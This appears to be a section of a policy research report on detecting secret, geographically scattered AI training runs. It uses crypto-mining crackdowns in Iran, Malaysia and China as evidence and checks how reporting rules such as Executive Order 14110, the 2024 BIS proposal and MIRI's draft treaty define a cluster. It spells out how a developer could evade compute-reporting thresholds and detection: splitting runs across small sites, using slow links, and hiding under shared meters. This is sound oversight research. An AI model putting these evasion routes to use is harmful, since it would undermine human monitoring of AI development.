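For a given q, the chance of exposure depends only on the number of sites multiplied by the number of months. The run of 10²⁵ FLOP from the earlier sections takes 293,000 chip-days, so with 16 H100s at each site it would need about 600 site-months if spreading the work across sites lost no efficiency. That could mean 600 sites for one month or 60 sites for ten. If q were 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure would be 45 per cent either way.

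Scattering a run wastes compute, though, and the waste grows with the number of sites. The next table adds this waste at Epoch AI's rate of 14.5 per cent for each doubling. Both values of q are invented, since nobody has measured how often such a site would be discovered.

| Sites | Length in months | Site-months | Exposure if q is 0.01% | Exposure if q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22 | 1,330 | 12% | 74% |
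| 100 | 15 | 1,470 | 14% | 77% |
| 600 | 3.5 | 2,090 | 19% | 88% |

Going from 60 sites to 600 shortens the run by more than 18 months but increases the chance of exposure, because the extra copies waste so much compute. The choice of q matters much more than the number of sites. If q were 1 per cent a month, exposure would be almost certain in every row. A regulator would therefore gain more by raising the risk of exposure at each site than by trying to influence their number.

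The formula leaves out several things. Installing the chips probably attracts more attention than running them, which would make a run with many sites easier to detect. Larger sites would need fewer site-months, but each would be easier to find. Finding one site may not lead inspectors to the others, but an accountant or manager at headquarters could reveal the whole run, however few sites it had.

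Repairs add to the risk. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 100-site run would have about 345 failures, or 23 a month, and many would require a technician to visit a site. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one for set-up and maintenance, and considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would report the network.

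### How often insiders talk

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers a rough check on that claim. It uses a similar formula, but with people and years instead of sites and months. Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out. The lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, came from the American mass surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. The highest, about 250 in a million, came from a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI.

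Applied to a training run that lasts two years, those rates give the following chances of a leak:

| People who know | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 84% |

The calculation treats the number of people as constant. If that number changes during the run, the formula has to add up the risk over time, as Grimes (2016) explains in *Correction*. A developer who opened sites gradually would face less risk early on than one who opened them all at once.

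These rates are probably too low for a training run. Grimes chose figures to favour the conspirators, for example by counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as if they knew about the surveillance programme. The estimates also exclude discovery by outsiders, and nobody was offering the insiders a reward. However, all three cases are secrets that came out, which biases the rates upward because secrets that people kept can't appear in the data.

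Even so, the table suggests that leaks are much more likely to expose the largest hidden runs than smaller ones. A network that employs 10,000 people might well have an informant, as MIRI expects. A run just above 10²⁵ FLOP might need only a few dozen people, and at leak rates close to these, most such teams would keep the secret for two years. Rewards would have to increase the leak rate many times over before a regulator could rely on informants to find a run of that size.

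## Cryptocurrency mining as a test of finding scattered computers

No government has announced catching a secret training run, so there are no known cases from which to estimate how often regulators would find one. Governments do have a long record of searching for cryptocurrency miners. Iran and Malaysia have spent years looking for mining machines in shops, houses and warehouses, and China banned mining outright in 2021. Like AI chips, these machines run day and night, use a lot of electricity and turn all of it into heat.

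Bitcoin miners compete to solve puzzles by making enormous numbers of guesses. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). The network's total guessing speed, called its hashrate, is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. Many miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards.

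### China's ban

China was once by far the largest mining country, with 69.3 per cent of the world's hashrate in early 2020, according to Cambridge University figures quoted by Fortune (2021). Its share had already dropped below half by March 2021, as ForkLog's *Study finds China stopped dominating Bitcoin mining before its ban* (2021) reports, and the mining ban followed in June.

The main map of where miners work, from Cambridge, showed China's share falling to zero in July and August 2021. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, took this to mean that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" Chinese mining. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's next update, *Bitcoin mining* (2022), put China's share at 22.29 per cent in September 2021 and 21.11 per cent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

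The way the Cambridge researchers measured mining is a more likely explanation, since miners could hardly have found or built that much secret capacity in a month. The researchers relied on location data from four mining pools, and a miner who connects through a server in another country appears to be there. They think many Chinese miners kept working through the summer behind foreign servers and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The map also showed 3.06 per cent in Germany and 1.97 per cent in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

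The total hashrate is harder to distort, because analysts can work it out from how quickly the network solves its puzzles. It fell from more than 190 EH/s before the ban to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, so the ban did shut down many machines, at least for a while. By December the total had almost recovered, as miners moved abroad or started up again.

Four years after the ban, the mining company Luxor estimated China's share at 14.06 per cent, or 145 EH/s, according to Bitcoin News. The share was smaller than in January 2022, but the whole network had become more than five times as fast, so Chinese mining had grown from about 40 EH/s to 145. Mining at 145 EH/s would use between 3 and 4 gigawatts with either of two 2025 machines that the Congressional Research Service describes, which is at least 300 times the power of the 10-megawatt training run in the earlier sections.

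A 2024 industry survey covering about 48 per cent of the network's hashrate produced very different results. China was not among the top five countries, even though Kazakhstan ranked fifth with only 2.6 per cent. The survey relied on companies' own answers, and miners operating illegally have little reason to respond. A compute reporting rule that relied on self-reporting would miss violators for the same reason.

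It isn't clear how much Chinese mining is hidden. Local officials may know about some of it and leave it alone, in which case the ban is a better test of a government's willingness to act than of its ability to find computers.

### Iran's campaign

Subsidised electricity makes mining very profitable in Iran, which also suffers from blackouts. The government licenses some miners and tries to close the rest. CoinDesk (2021) reported that in 18 months the authorities had shut 1,620 illegal farms that together used 250 megawatts. A few months later, according to Fortune, about 85 per cent of mining was still unlicensed, and the government was using spies to look for machines in places including homes and mosques.

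By March 2025, Iran's state electricity company, Tavanir, had seized more than 240,000 mining machines in three years, with an estimated draw of 800 megawatts, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). Estimates of how many it missed vary. IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) puts the number at three times the seizures, or about 720,000. An official at Tehran's electricity company put the number of active machines at roughly 427,000, using over 1,400 megawatts, in WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*. Neither report explains the basis for its estimate.

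The mining pools' data would have been almost useless to Iranian inspectors. The Cambridge map put Iran's share of the network at 0.12 per cent in January 2022. The whole network drew 12 to 17 gigawatts that year, depending on the estimate, so Iran's share should have been 15 to 20 megawatts. Over the next three years, Tavanir seized machines that drew at least forty times that much. Iranian machines may have been older and used more power per guess, but that could explain only part of the difference.

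Some mines were found because they overloaded the local grid. Iran International describes one that caused voltage drops across its neighbourhood, which led residents to complain. Staff from a provincial power company also stopped a vehicle carrying 26 machines. Tavanir has offered the public a reward of one million toman, about $23, for each illegal machine they report, according to Protos' *Iran is offering $20 bounty to snitch on illegal crypto miners*. A neighbour who reported a farm of 14 machines, the average size of those found in Tehran Province, would earn a little over $300.

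### Malaysia's campaign

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator obtains electricity properly and pays taxes, but many miners don't. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises where miners stole electricity between 2020 and August 2025. The utility lost at least 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. A telecoms expert told DW that the true loss was probably higher, because the figure covers only premises that inspectors found.

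The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes how the search works. Drones fly over shops and abandoned houses looking for unexpected heat, while police on the ground carry sensors that pick up irregular power use. Residents report strange noises. The utility has added smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspects. The miners respond by moving often. One large operation set up in a mostly empty shopping mall in early 2022 and had gone by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of it went viral.

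Finding the machines did not always lead to their owners. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that 75,578 machines were seized in 3,049 raids, and The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports 629 arrests. Even if every arrest came from a different raid, nearly four in five raids ended without one. The deputy energy minister has since warned landlords that they may be held responsible for what their tenants do, according to Malay Mail (2026), which gives landlords a reason to check.

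He also put the current loss at about 700 million ringgit a year. The earlier total averages roughly 800 million a year, so the raids seem to have reduced the theft only slightly, if at all.

### How small the sites were

The official figures roughly indicate the size of the mines inspectors found. Tavanir's totals imply about 3.3 kilowatts per machine, and the table uses that rate to estimate power use for the two campaigns with only machine counts.

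| Campaign | Sites found | Machines per site | Draw per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 18 months to January 2021 | 1,620 | Not reported | 154 kW |
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 raids | 25 | About 80 kW |
| Tehran Province | 104 | 14 | 32 kW |
| Alborz Province, March to June 2025 | 26 | 6 | About 20 kW |

These sites draw about as much power as those of a thinly scattered training run, which would each need 100 kilowatts if the run used 100 sites and 17 kilowatts if it used 600. The mining sites are 65 to 500 times smaller than the 10-megawatt facilities that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliably detectable by satellite. Governments can therefore find thousands of sites this small when they have electricity records, police and cooperative neighbours.

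The figures don't include how many innocent premises inspectors searched or which method led to which raid, so they can't replace the invented false-alarm rates in the section on power and heat. A foreign inspector would also lack these domestic sources of information unless the host country shared them.

### Counting miners in the United States

American miners mostly operate openly, yet the federal government has only a rough idea of how much electricity they use. Its energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), tried to work it out in two ways. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) first took Cambridge's estimate of the whole network's consumption and multiplied it by the American share of mining:

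67 to 240 terawatt-hours × 38 per cent ≈ 25 to 91 terawatt-hours

This was between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of American electricity use in 2023. The 38 per cent figure was already two years old and came from the same pool data that had shown no mining in China for two months.

For the second estimate, the agency compiled a list of 137 mining facilities from company reports, trade publications, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It found the maximum power use of 101 of them, which totalled 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 102 megawatts each. The agency evidently found mainly big sites through public sources, as Epoch AI did for its catalogue of AI data centres. The agency noted that mining operations range from single workstations to very large data centres and often move, which makes them hard to pick out among millions of electricity customers.

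Press articles and company reports also linked miners to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, which the agency could then track in its own records. Their output rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in. A similar jump elsewhere might lead inspectors to a site that generates its own electricity and so doesn't appear in the utility's records, but only if the generator has to file reports.

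In January 2024 the agency obtained emergency permission to survey miners monthly for six months. The survey was mandatory and went to 82 companies, according to Rowe's *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (2024). On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. The next day a federal court blocked the survey for two weeks, according to New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Wins Order Blocking Dep’t of Energy’s Unlawful Demand* (2024). The parties settled on 1 March, according to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024). The agency withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any answers it had received, according to Utility Dive.

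The dispute was largely about the agency's use of an emergency procedure without the usual public comment, so it doesn't show that American law forbids such questions. The agency planned a second survey through the normal process, but by April 2026 it hadn't tried again to survey miners, according to the Congressional Research Service. A two-year delay would matter far more to someone looking for a training run, which might last a few months.

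In November 2026 the agency proposed an annual survey of data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, and it expects about 1,400 responses, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). If a 10-megawatt run were split across ten sites, each would barely meet that threshold, and if it were split across a hundred, none would. The agency would publish only combined figures because a law protects individual answers, so the survey would probably do little to help a regulator investigate a particular building. Proposed grid reliability standards would start at 50 megawatts, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026).

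### What Iran's seizures imply for a training run

Iran's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly a determined government finds hidden machines. If the number of active machines stayed about the same over the three years, the monthly rate was:

240,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 6,700 machines seized each month

6,700 ÷ 720,000 ≈ 0.9 per cent of active machines

6,700 ÷ 427,000 ≈ 1.6 per cent, using the lower estimate of active machines

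For lack of data, the section on the costs of hiding uses assumed values for the monthly risk that a site is found, 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. Iran's rate is at least 0.9 per cent, nine times the higher value. The 100-site run in that section lasts about 14.7 months, or 1,470 site-months. At 0.9 per cent a month, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one site. For the developer to have an even chance of losing none, the monthly risk per site would have to be below about 0.05 per cent, which means each site would have to be 20 to 33 times harder to find than an Iranian mining machine.

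This estimate is shaky. It counts machines rather than sites, inspectors may have found the biggest mines first, and the number of active machines is little better than a guess. But it replaces a vague question with a more useful one, whether training sites really would be 20 or 30 times harder to find than mines.

### Why a training site could be harder to find

Theft probably makes the biggest difference. Malaysia's utility was looking for stolen electricity, and it found mines because so many miners steal. The 13,827 premises it found don't include miners who paid their bills. A utility can detect theft by comparing the electricity it sends to a street with the amount its customers' meters record there, and it has a strong financial reason to do so.

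An AI developer would gain little by stealing electricity. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, but for a scattered training run it would cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware, so the saving wouldn't justify the risk of attracting inspectors. A site that pays its bills and has a proper grid connection wouldn't leave unexplained losses or cause voltage drops, and the electricity company would have no more reason to report it than any other paying customer.

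Miners also tend to go where electricity is cheap, so inspectors know where to look. A developer training an AI model can afford ordinary electricity prices and could choose locations for other reasons, including how closely the authorities watch them.

Most Bitcoin mining machines are built only for mining, so a police officer who finds a rack of them knows what they are for. AI servers in an office, however, might be training a secret model or doing lawful work for a hospital. Inspectors would have to examine the software and records to tell which, unless the law required owners to register the chips and made it an offence not to.

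### Why a training site could be easier to find

Mines don't depend on each other, so a raid on one doesn't stop the others from earning money, even if criminal syndicates run many of them, as Malaysia's deputy energy minister suspects. A mining machine sends little more than answers to puzzles, but the sites in a training run have to keep exchanging updates to the same model. One site's connection records could therefore lead inspectors to the others.

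China's disappearing miners show the risk of relying on those connections. A mining pool is a hub, much like the synchroniser in Decoupled DiLoCo, but for many of the miners its records listed the addresses of other people's servers. Inspectors who seized a training hub might have the same problem, and would then need help from the companies that ran the intermediate servers.

Training also ties up much more money for longer before it produces anything valuable. A miner earns coins from the start, so losing a few machines after several months may be an acceptable business expense. That may be why years of raids haven't ended mining in Malaysia. After the same number of months, a developer has only a partly trained model. With newer training methods, a run can continue after losing a few sites, but a raid that led to the people in charge could waste the whole investment.

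The people behind a large training run would also be harder to replace than those behind a small mine. Running a small mine takes some electrical work and machines that anyone can buy. A large training run needs engineers who can keep hundreds of sites working on one model, and they would know what they were building. Rewards for informants should therefore work better than Iran's reward of $23 a machine, but only if the informants trust the government offering them.

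The need for scarce chips may help investigators most, but mining shows that having few manufacturers isn't enough to make machines easy to find. Three companies, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, make more than 85 per cent of Bitcoin mining machines. Governments could have asked them who bought the machines and followed the sales from there. The reports on Iran and Malaysia instead describe searches for heat, noise and stolen power after the machines were running. AI chips are more expensive, and the United States already investigates where some of them go, but a regulator would still need records of resales and transfers to do better than governments did with mining machines.

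Bitcoin researchers can also estimate the total hashrate without finding a single machine, so they know when they have failed to locate a large part of it. AI inspectors have no comparable measure of the world's AI training. The nearest equivalent is the number of AI chips produced minus those whose location inspectors have confirmed, but many of the remaining chips would be idle, broken or doing legal work.

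## How reporting rules define a computing cluster

Inspectors would have less to search for if owners had to report their chips and training runs. Whether a distributed run has to be reported depends on what the rule counts. A rule that counts chips in one place, or on one fast network, treats the run as many small clusters that may each be exempt. Counting all the compute used to train a model would cover the run wherever the chips are, but the regulator would have to rely on the developer to declare it.

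### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both methods. According to the official text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose other criteria, a cluster counted only if it met three conditions together:

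- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- Their theoretical maximum speed for AI training was 10²⁰ operations per second.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct cable.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, twice its 16-bit speed:

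10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The order didn't specify a precision. At 16 bits, the threshold would be about 101,000 H100s, but "theoretical maximum" suggests using the chip's faster speed at lower precision, which reduces the threshold to about 50,500. Even that many would draw 50 to 75 megawatts, far above the size at which satellites reliably detect a data centre.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the two thresholds are fairly consistent. But a cluster a fifth as large could do the same work in under five months without having to be reported. The biological threshold was much less consistent with the cluster threshold. At 16-bit precision, 100 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in about a month, but they would be roughly 500 times too few to count as a cluster.

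Because companies had to report both large models and large clusters, the government could check one report against the other. If a company reported a large cluster but no large model, officials could ask what the cluster was for. A developer who spread a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations across separate sites still had to report the model but might have no cluster to report. Officials would then have nothing to check the model report against.

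The order's provisions for cloud companies had a bigger gap. They directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim definition covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met all three conditions. Read literally, the definition left out a foreign developer who trained a model with 10²⁷ operations on several sites of 40,000 H100s each.

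The order also called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to record how customers paid and which internet addresses they used. Those records might have helped investigators link accounts at different providers.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of the reporting rules. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but added "without sparsity". Some chips can skip certain zeros in a calculation, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed that this allows. If the rules counted that doubled speed, a cluster would need only about 25,000 H100s to reach the threshold.

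The Bureau also raised the link speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Two data centres connected by fast enough fibre could therefore count as one cluster. But the proposed definition still referred to "data center networking", which the Bureau didn't define, so an owner could argue that a cable between two cities doesn't qualify.

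Suppose a company owns 52,000 H100s, slightly more than enough to reach the threshold at 8-bit precision. The table shows whether it would have had to report a cluster. In the two-site examples, each data centre holds half the chips and connects them with fast links.

| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One data centre with 400 Gbit/s links | Yes | Yes |
| One data centre with 200 Gbit/s links | Yes | No |
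| Two data centres joined at 400 Gbit/s | No | Probably |
| Two data centres joined at 5 Gbit/s | No | No |
| 3,250 sites with 16 chips each | No | No |

The second arrangement would be unusual, since Rahman describes connections of at least 400 Gbit/s as standard in modern data centres. The fourth is a bigger problem, because Google's test across four regions showed that sites joined at that speed can train one model together. A fast network was a reasonable sign of large-scale training when the government wrote the order, but the first DiLoCo paper came out the following month.

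The proposal's other test covered scattered runs better because it applied to "any AI model training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. Its definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter of runs planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The test relied on developers to report their own runs, so presumably it would have missed any run a developer intended to hide.

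It is less clear how the rule would have applied to an open network. The Bureau's definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons", which might describe the contributors to a model like Covenant-72B. But the rule covered only American persons and organisations and people in the United States, and it didn't specify which member of a group should file. It is also unclear whether a contributor who did a twentieth of the work would be "conducting" the run.

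The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Heim and Pilz think a regulator could simply ask much the same companies about their chips.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and there appears to be no formal notice of withdrawal. Before the change of government, LawAI expected the reporting requirements to last unless a new administration scrapped them.

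A later administration might be able to revive the reporting rules without a new law. The Bureau based its proposal on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. It had already used that power in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of AI developers. A revived rule would depend on Congress keeping section 705 in force. If the rule used the 2024 definition, it would still miss clusters joined by slow links.

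### Rules that count the whole training run

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 count the compute used to train a model, so they don't need to define a cluster. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ whether it takes place in one building or 600.

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Ansari lists the resulting duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman, it requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

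Both laws cover a distributed run, but a regulator can't enforce either without knowing about the run. Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three includes an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every run. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require testing.

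This may not matter much for a company that plans to sell its model. Outsiders can estimate a released model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, as they could for Covenant-72B, so they might catch a false figure. Hiding a run would also cost far more than it is worth to avoid duties as light as transparency reports. Rahman estimates that a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. If a developer keeps its model secret, outsiders have much less information for estimating the compute.

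The choice of threshold also affects how easy a law is to evade. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because training runs have grown quickly. By Rahman's estimates, that would make the hardware for secretly crossing it about 120 times as expensive, at least on slow connections. But models between the current and proposed thresholds would no longer be automatically presumed to pose systemic risk.

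### Size limits in other American rules

Since the order was revoked, American officials have used size thresholds for purposes other than reporting training runs. The White House's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, enough for roughly 67,000 to 100,000 H100s. The definition applies to one facility at a time, like the cluster test of 2023. Unlike that test, it gives developers a reason to be counted, because projects above the threshold can get faster permits.

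In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes licensing tiers based on planned computing capacity, under which shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips counted as relatively modest. By Epoch AI's approximate conversion rate for Blackwell chips, 1,000 GB300s equal about 2,500 H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about four months.

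The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the draft as preliminary.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty with much lower limits because it is meant to stop dangerous AI development, not to keep governments informed about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Rahman adds that the limit for fine-tuning an existing model would be 10²³ FLOP.

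The ban would have ruled out some models that are already well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute.

To enforce these limits, the treaty would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 8-bit precision, they are about 3,000 times slower than a cluster at the American threshold.

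MIRI reproduces the definition. Chips above the limit form a covered cluster if any one of the following is true:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The American order covered a cluster only if it met every condition, whereas the definition from MIRI's researchers requires meeting only one. The last condition in MIRI's definition covers a distributed run however slow its connections are, and would cover every arrangement in the earlier table if the sites were training one model.

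MIRI's researchers chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any connection to a home or ordinary business. They wanted to avoid catching people who didn't know they owned part of a cluster. Adding up the connections partly defeats that purpose, because 600 unrelated offices with 100 Mbit/s each have a total of 60 Gbit/s, the same as 600 sites working together. The drafters presumably didn't mean to count such offices, and the wording would need to make this clear.

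The condition about shared work could also affect groups that aren't trying to evade the treaty. If several universities with eight H100s each trained a model together, their machines would form a covered cluster, although no university's machines would on their own. The treaty would have to specify who registers the cluster and what happens when a member leaves.

A limit of 16 H100s makes it much harder for an unregistered site to evade the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP than to evade monitoring, which starts at 10²² FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about half that at 8-bit precision. They would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so an unregistered site could, on its own, carry out a run that was supposed to be monitored.

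The ban is harder to enforce against a distributed run, because an inspector who finds a small site has to show that it is part of a larger run. MIRI acknowledges that the owner could deny this.

### The memory limit

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory threshold. A cluster now also exceeds the limit if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if together they are slower than 16 H100s.

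The original definition measured only speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A site with these chips could hold a much larger model while remaining exempt. Rahman calculates that the new limit reduces the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates that a developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, which would make the run easier to detect.

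According to MIRI's blog post, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's paper estimates an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, from $31 million to about $46 million. The two figures may refer to runs of different sizes, or Rahman may have revised the estimate, since the blog post summarised the paper before its publication.

Both figures could overstate the amendment's benefits. In Rahman's calculations, the cheapest arrangements for reaching 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already stay within 1,280 gigabytes of memory at each site. The memory limit would therefore add nothing to the estimated cost of crossing 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's threshold for a ban. It would do more to restrict runs of intermediate size and the quality of the models they produce.

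Rahman rates the burden on everyone else as low. Research workstations usually have four to eight chips, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, half the limit. But the change would affect some laboratories with newer hardware. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep only nine without registering, down from 16.

The revised definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the memory on graphics cards, so large gaming cafés might have to register. But MIRI and Rahman both explain the limit in terms of high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind used in data-centre chips, and Rahman expects rendering farms with ordinary graphics memory to be exempt. The treaty would exempt the cafés if it referred to high-bandwidth memory instead.

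## Who could hide a scattered run

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect many more owners than the American threshold of about 50,000 H100s, but most of them could not train a large model in secret and would have no reason to try. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes a rule from the theory of treaty verification for when a rational actor cheats:

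chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is below 50 per cent. If the gain is nine times the penalty, cheating is worthwhile when that chance is below 90 per cent. This calculation leaves out the cost of hiding, which is high for a scattered run. Someone who would spend more on hiding than they could gain won't try, even if they are certain to escape.

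The table applies this to five kinds of actor. The figures for chips and people are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Actor | Computing power within reach (H100-equivalents) | Reason to hide | Signs that remain | People who must keep the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud or AI company | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Very little now, much more under a ban | Chip orders, accounts, known sites, staff | Hundreds |
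| Well-funded smaller company | Hundreds to thousands | Little now, much more under a ban | Chip orders or rentals, electricity use, investors, staff | Dozens to hundreds |
| State | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Strong if its rivals have agreed to stop | Satellite images, foreign chip sales, spies, defectors | Hundreds to thousands |
| Criminal or extremist group | Probably tens to hundreds | Hides everything, but has little need to train a large model | Black-market purchases, electricity use, informants | Dozens |
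| Open community of volunteers | About 400 in its largest known run | None, since it has to recruit | Public records | Secrecy isn't possible |

### The companies with the most chips

The dozen or so companies on Heim and Pilz's list are the easiest to watch, through their accounts, building sites and requests for power.

They also gain very little by hiding while the law requires little more than reports and risk assessments. Rahman calls the extra cost of evasion "economically unpalatable" today, but thinks developers might pay it if regulation became a serious obstacle.

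A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would be such an obstacle. A company that broke it could have a model that law-abiding competitors could not build, but would have trouble selling the model because customers and rivals would ask how it was trained. The temptation would be strongest for a company that could profit from the model privately, for example by using it for research.

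Even then, a large company might not bother with secret sites. Parshall says inspectors have to establish both that they know about all the chips and, separately, that the chips they know about are doing what the owner declared. A company with hundreds of thousands of declared chips could more easily lie about what some of them are doing than hide extra ones. The 10,000 H100s that could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month are less than 2 per cent of what xAI owned at the end of 2025. Searching the country for hidden buildings would not reveal this kind of cheating, so inspectors would have to monitor the declared data centres from inside.

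### Smaller companies

A smaller company has less money, but possibly enough to hide a run. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six start-ups working on decentralised training and computing had raised about $145 million between them. These companies work openly, but their combined funding is almost five times what Rahman thinks the hardware for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost.

Rahman estimates that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost $3.8 billion, more than nearly any start-up could afford. Using a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assuming faster connections, Parshall finds that a two-year run of that size would need 298 sites within MIRI's limits, compared with 4,706 in Rahman's cheapest arrangement. At Rahman's price of roughly $50,000 for each installed H100, 298 sites would cost about $240 million. No published run has come close to testing either estimate, so a regulator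 shouldn't assume that only the largest companies can afford 10²⁶ FLOP.

Parshall is more optimistic about finding the sites than Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect small steady loads to go unnoticed among millions of ordinary customers. With cooling, a site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall calculates that only 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and few of the larger ones draw power that steadily. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only six did. The sample wasn't representative, and the analysis leaves out sites such as pumping stations, but it suggests that a domestic regulator with access to meter data could narrow the search a great deal.

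The search is harder if each site shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall counts about 235,000 American premises big enough to hide a site this way. Inspectors choosing among them at random would need about 1,200 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 298 sites within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 15 sites, so the same chance would require about 21,000 visits a year. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year, so this is possible but expensive. Both estimates assume that inspectors never overlook a site they visit.

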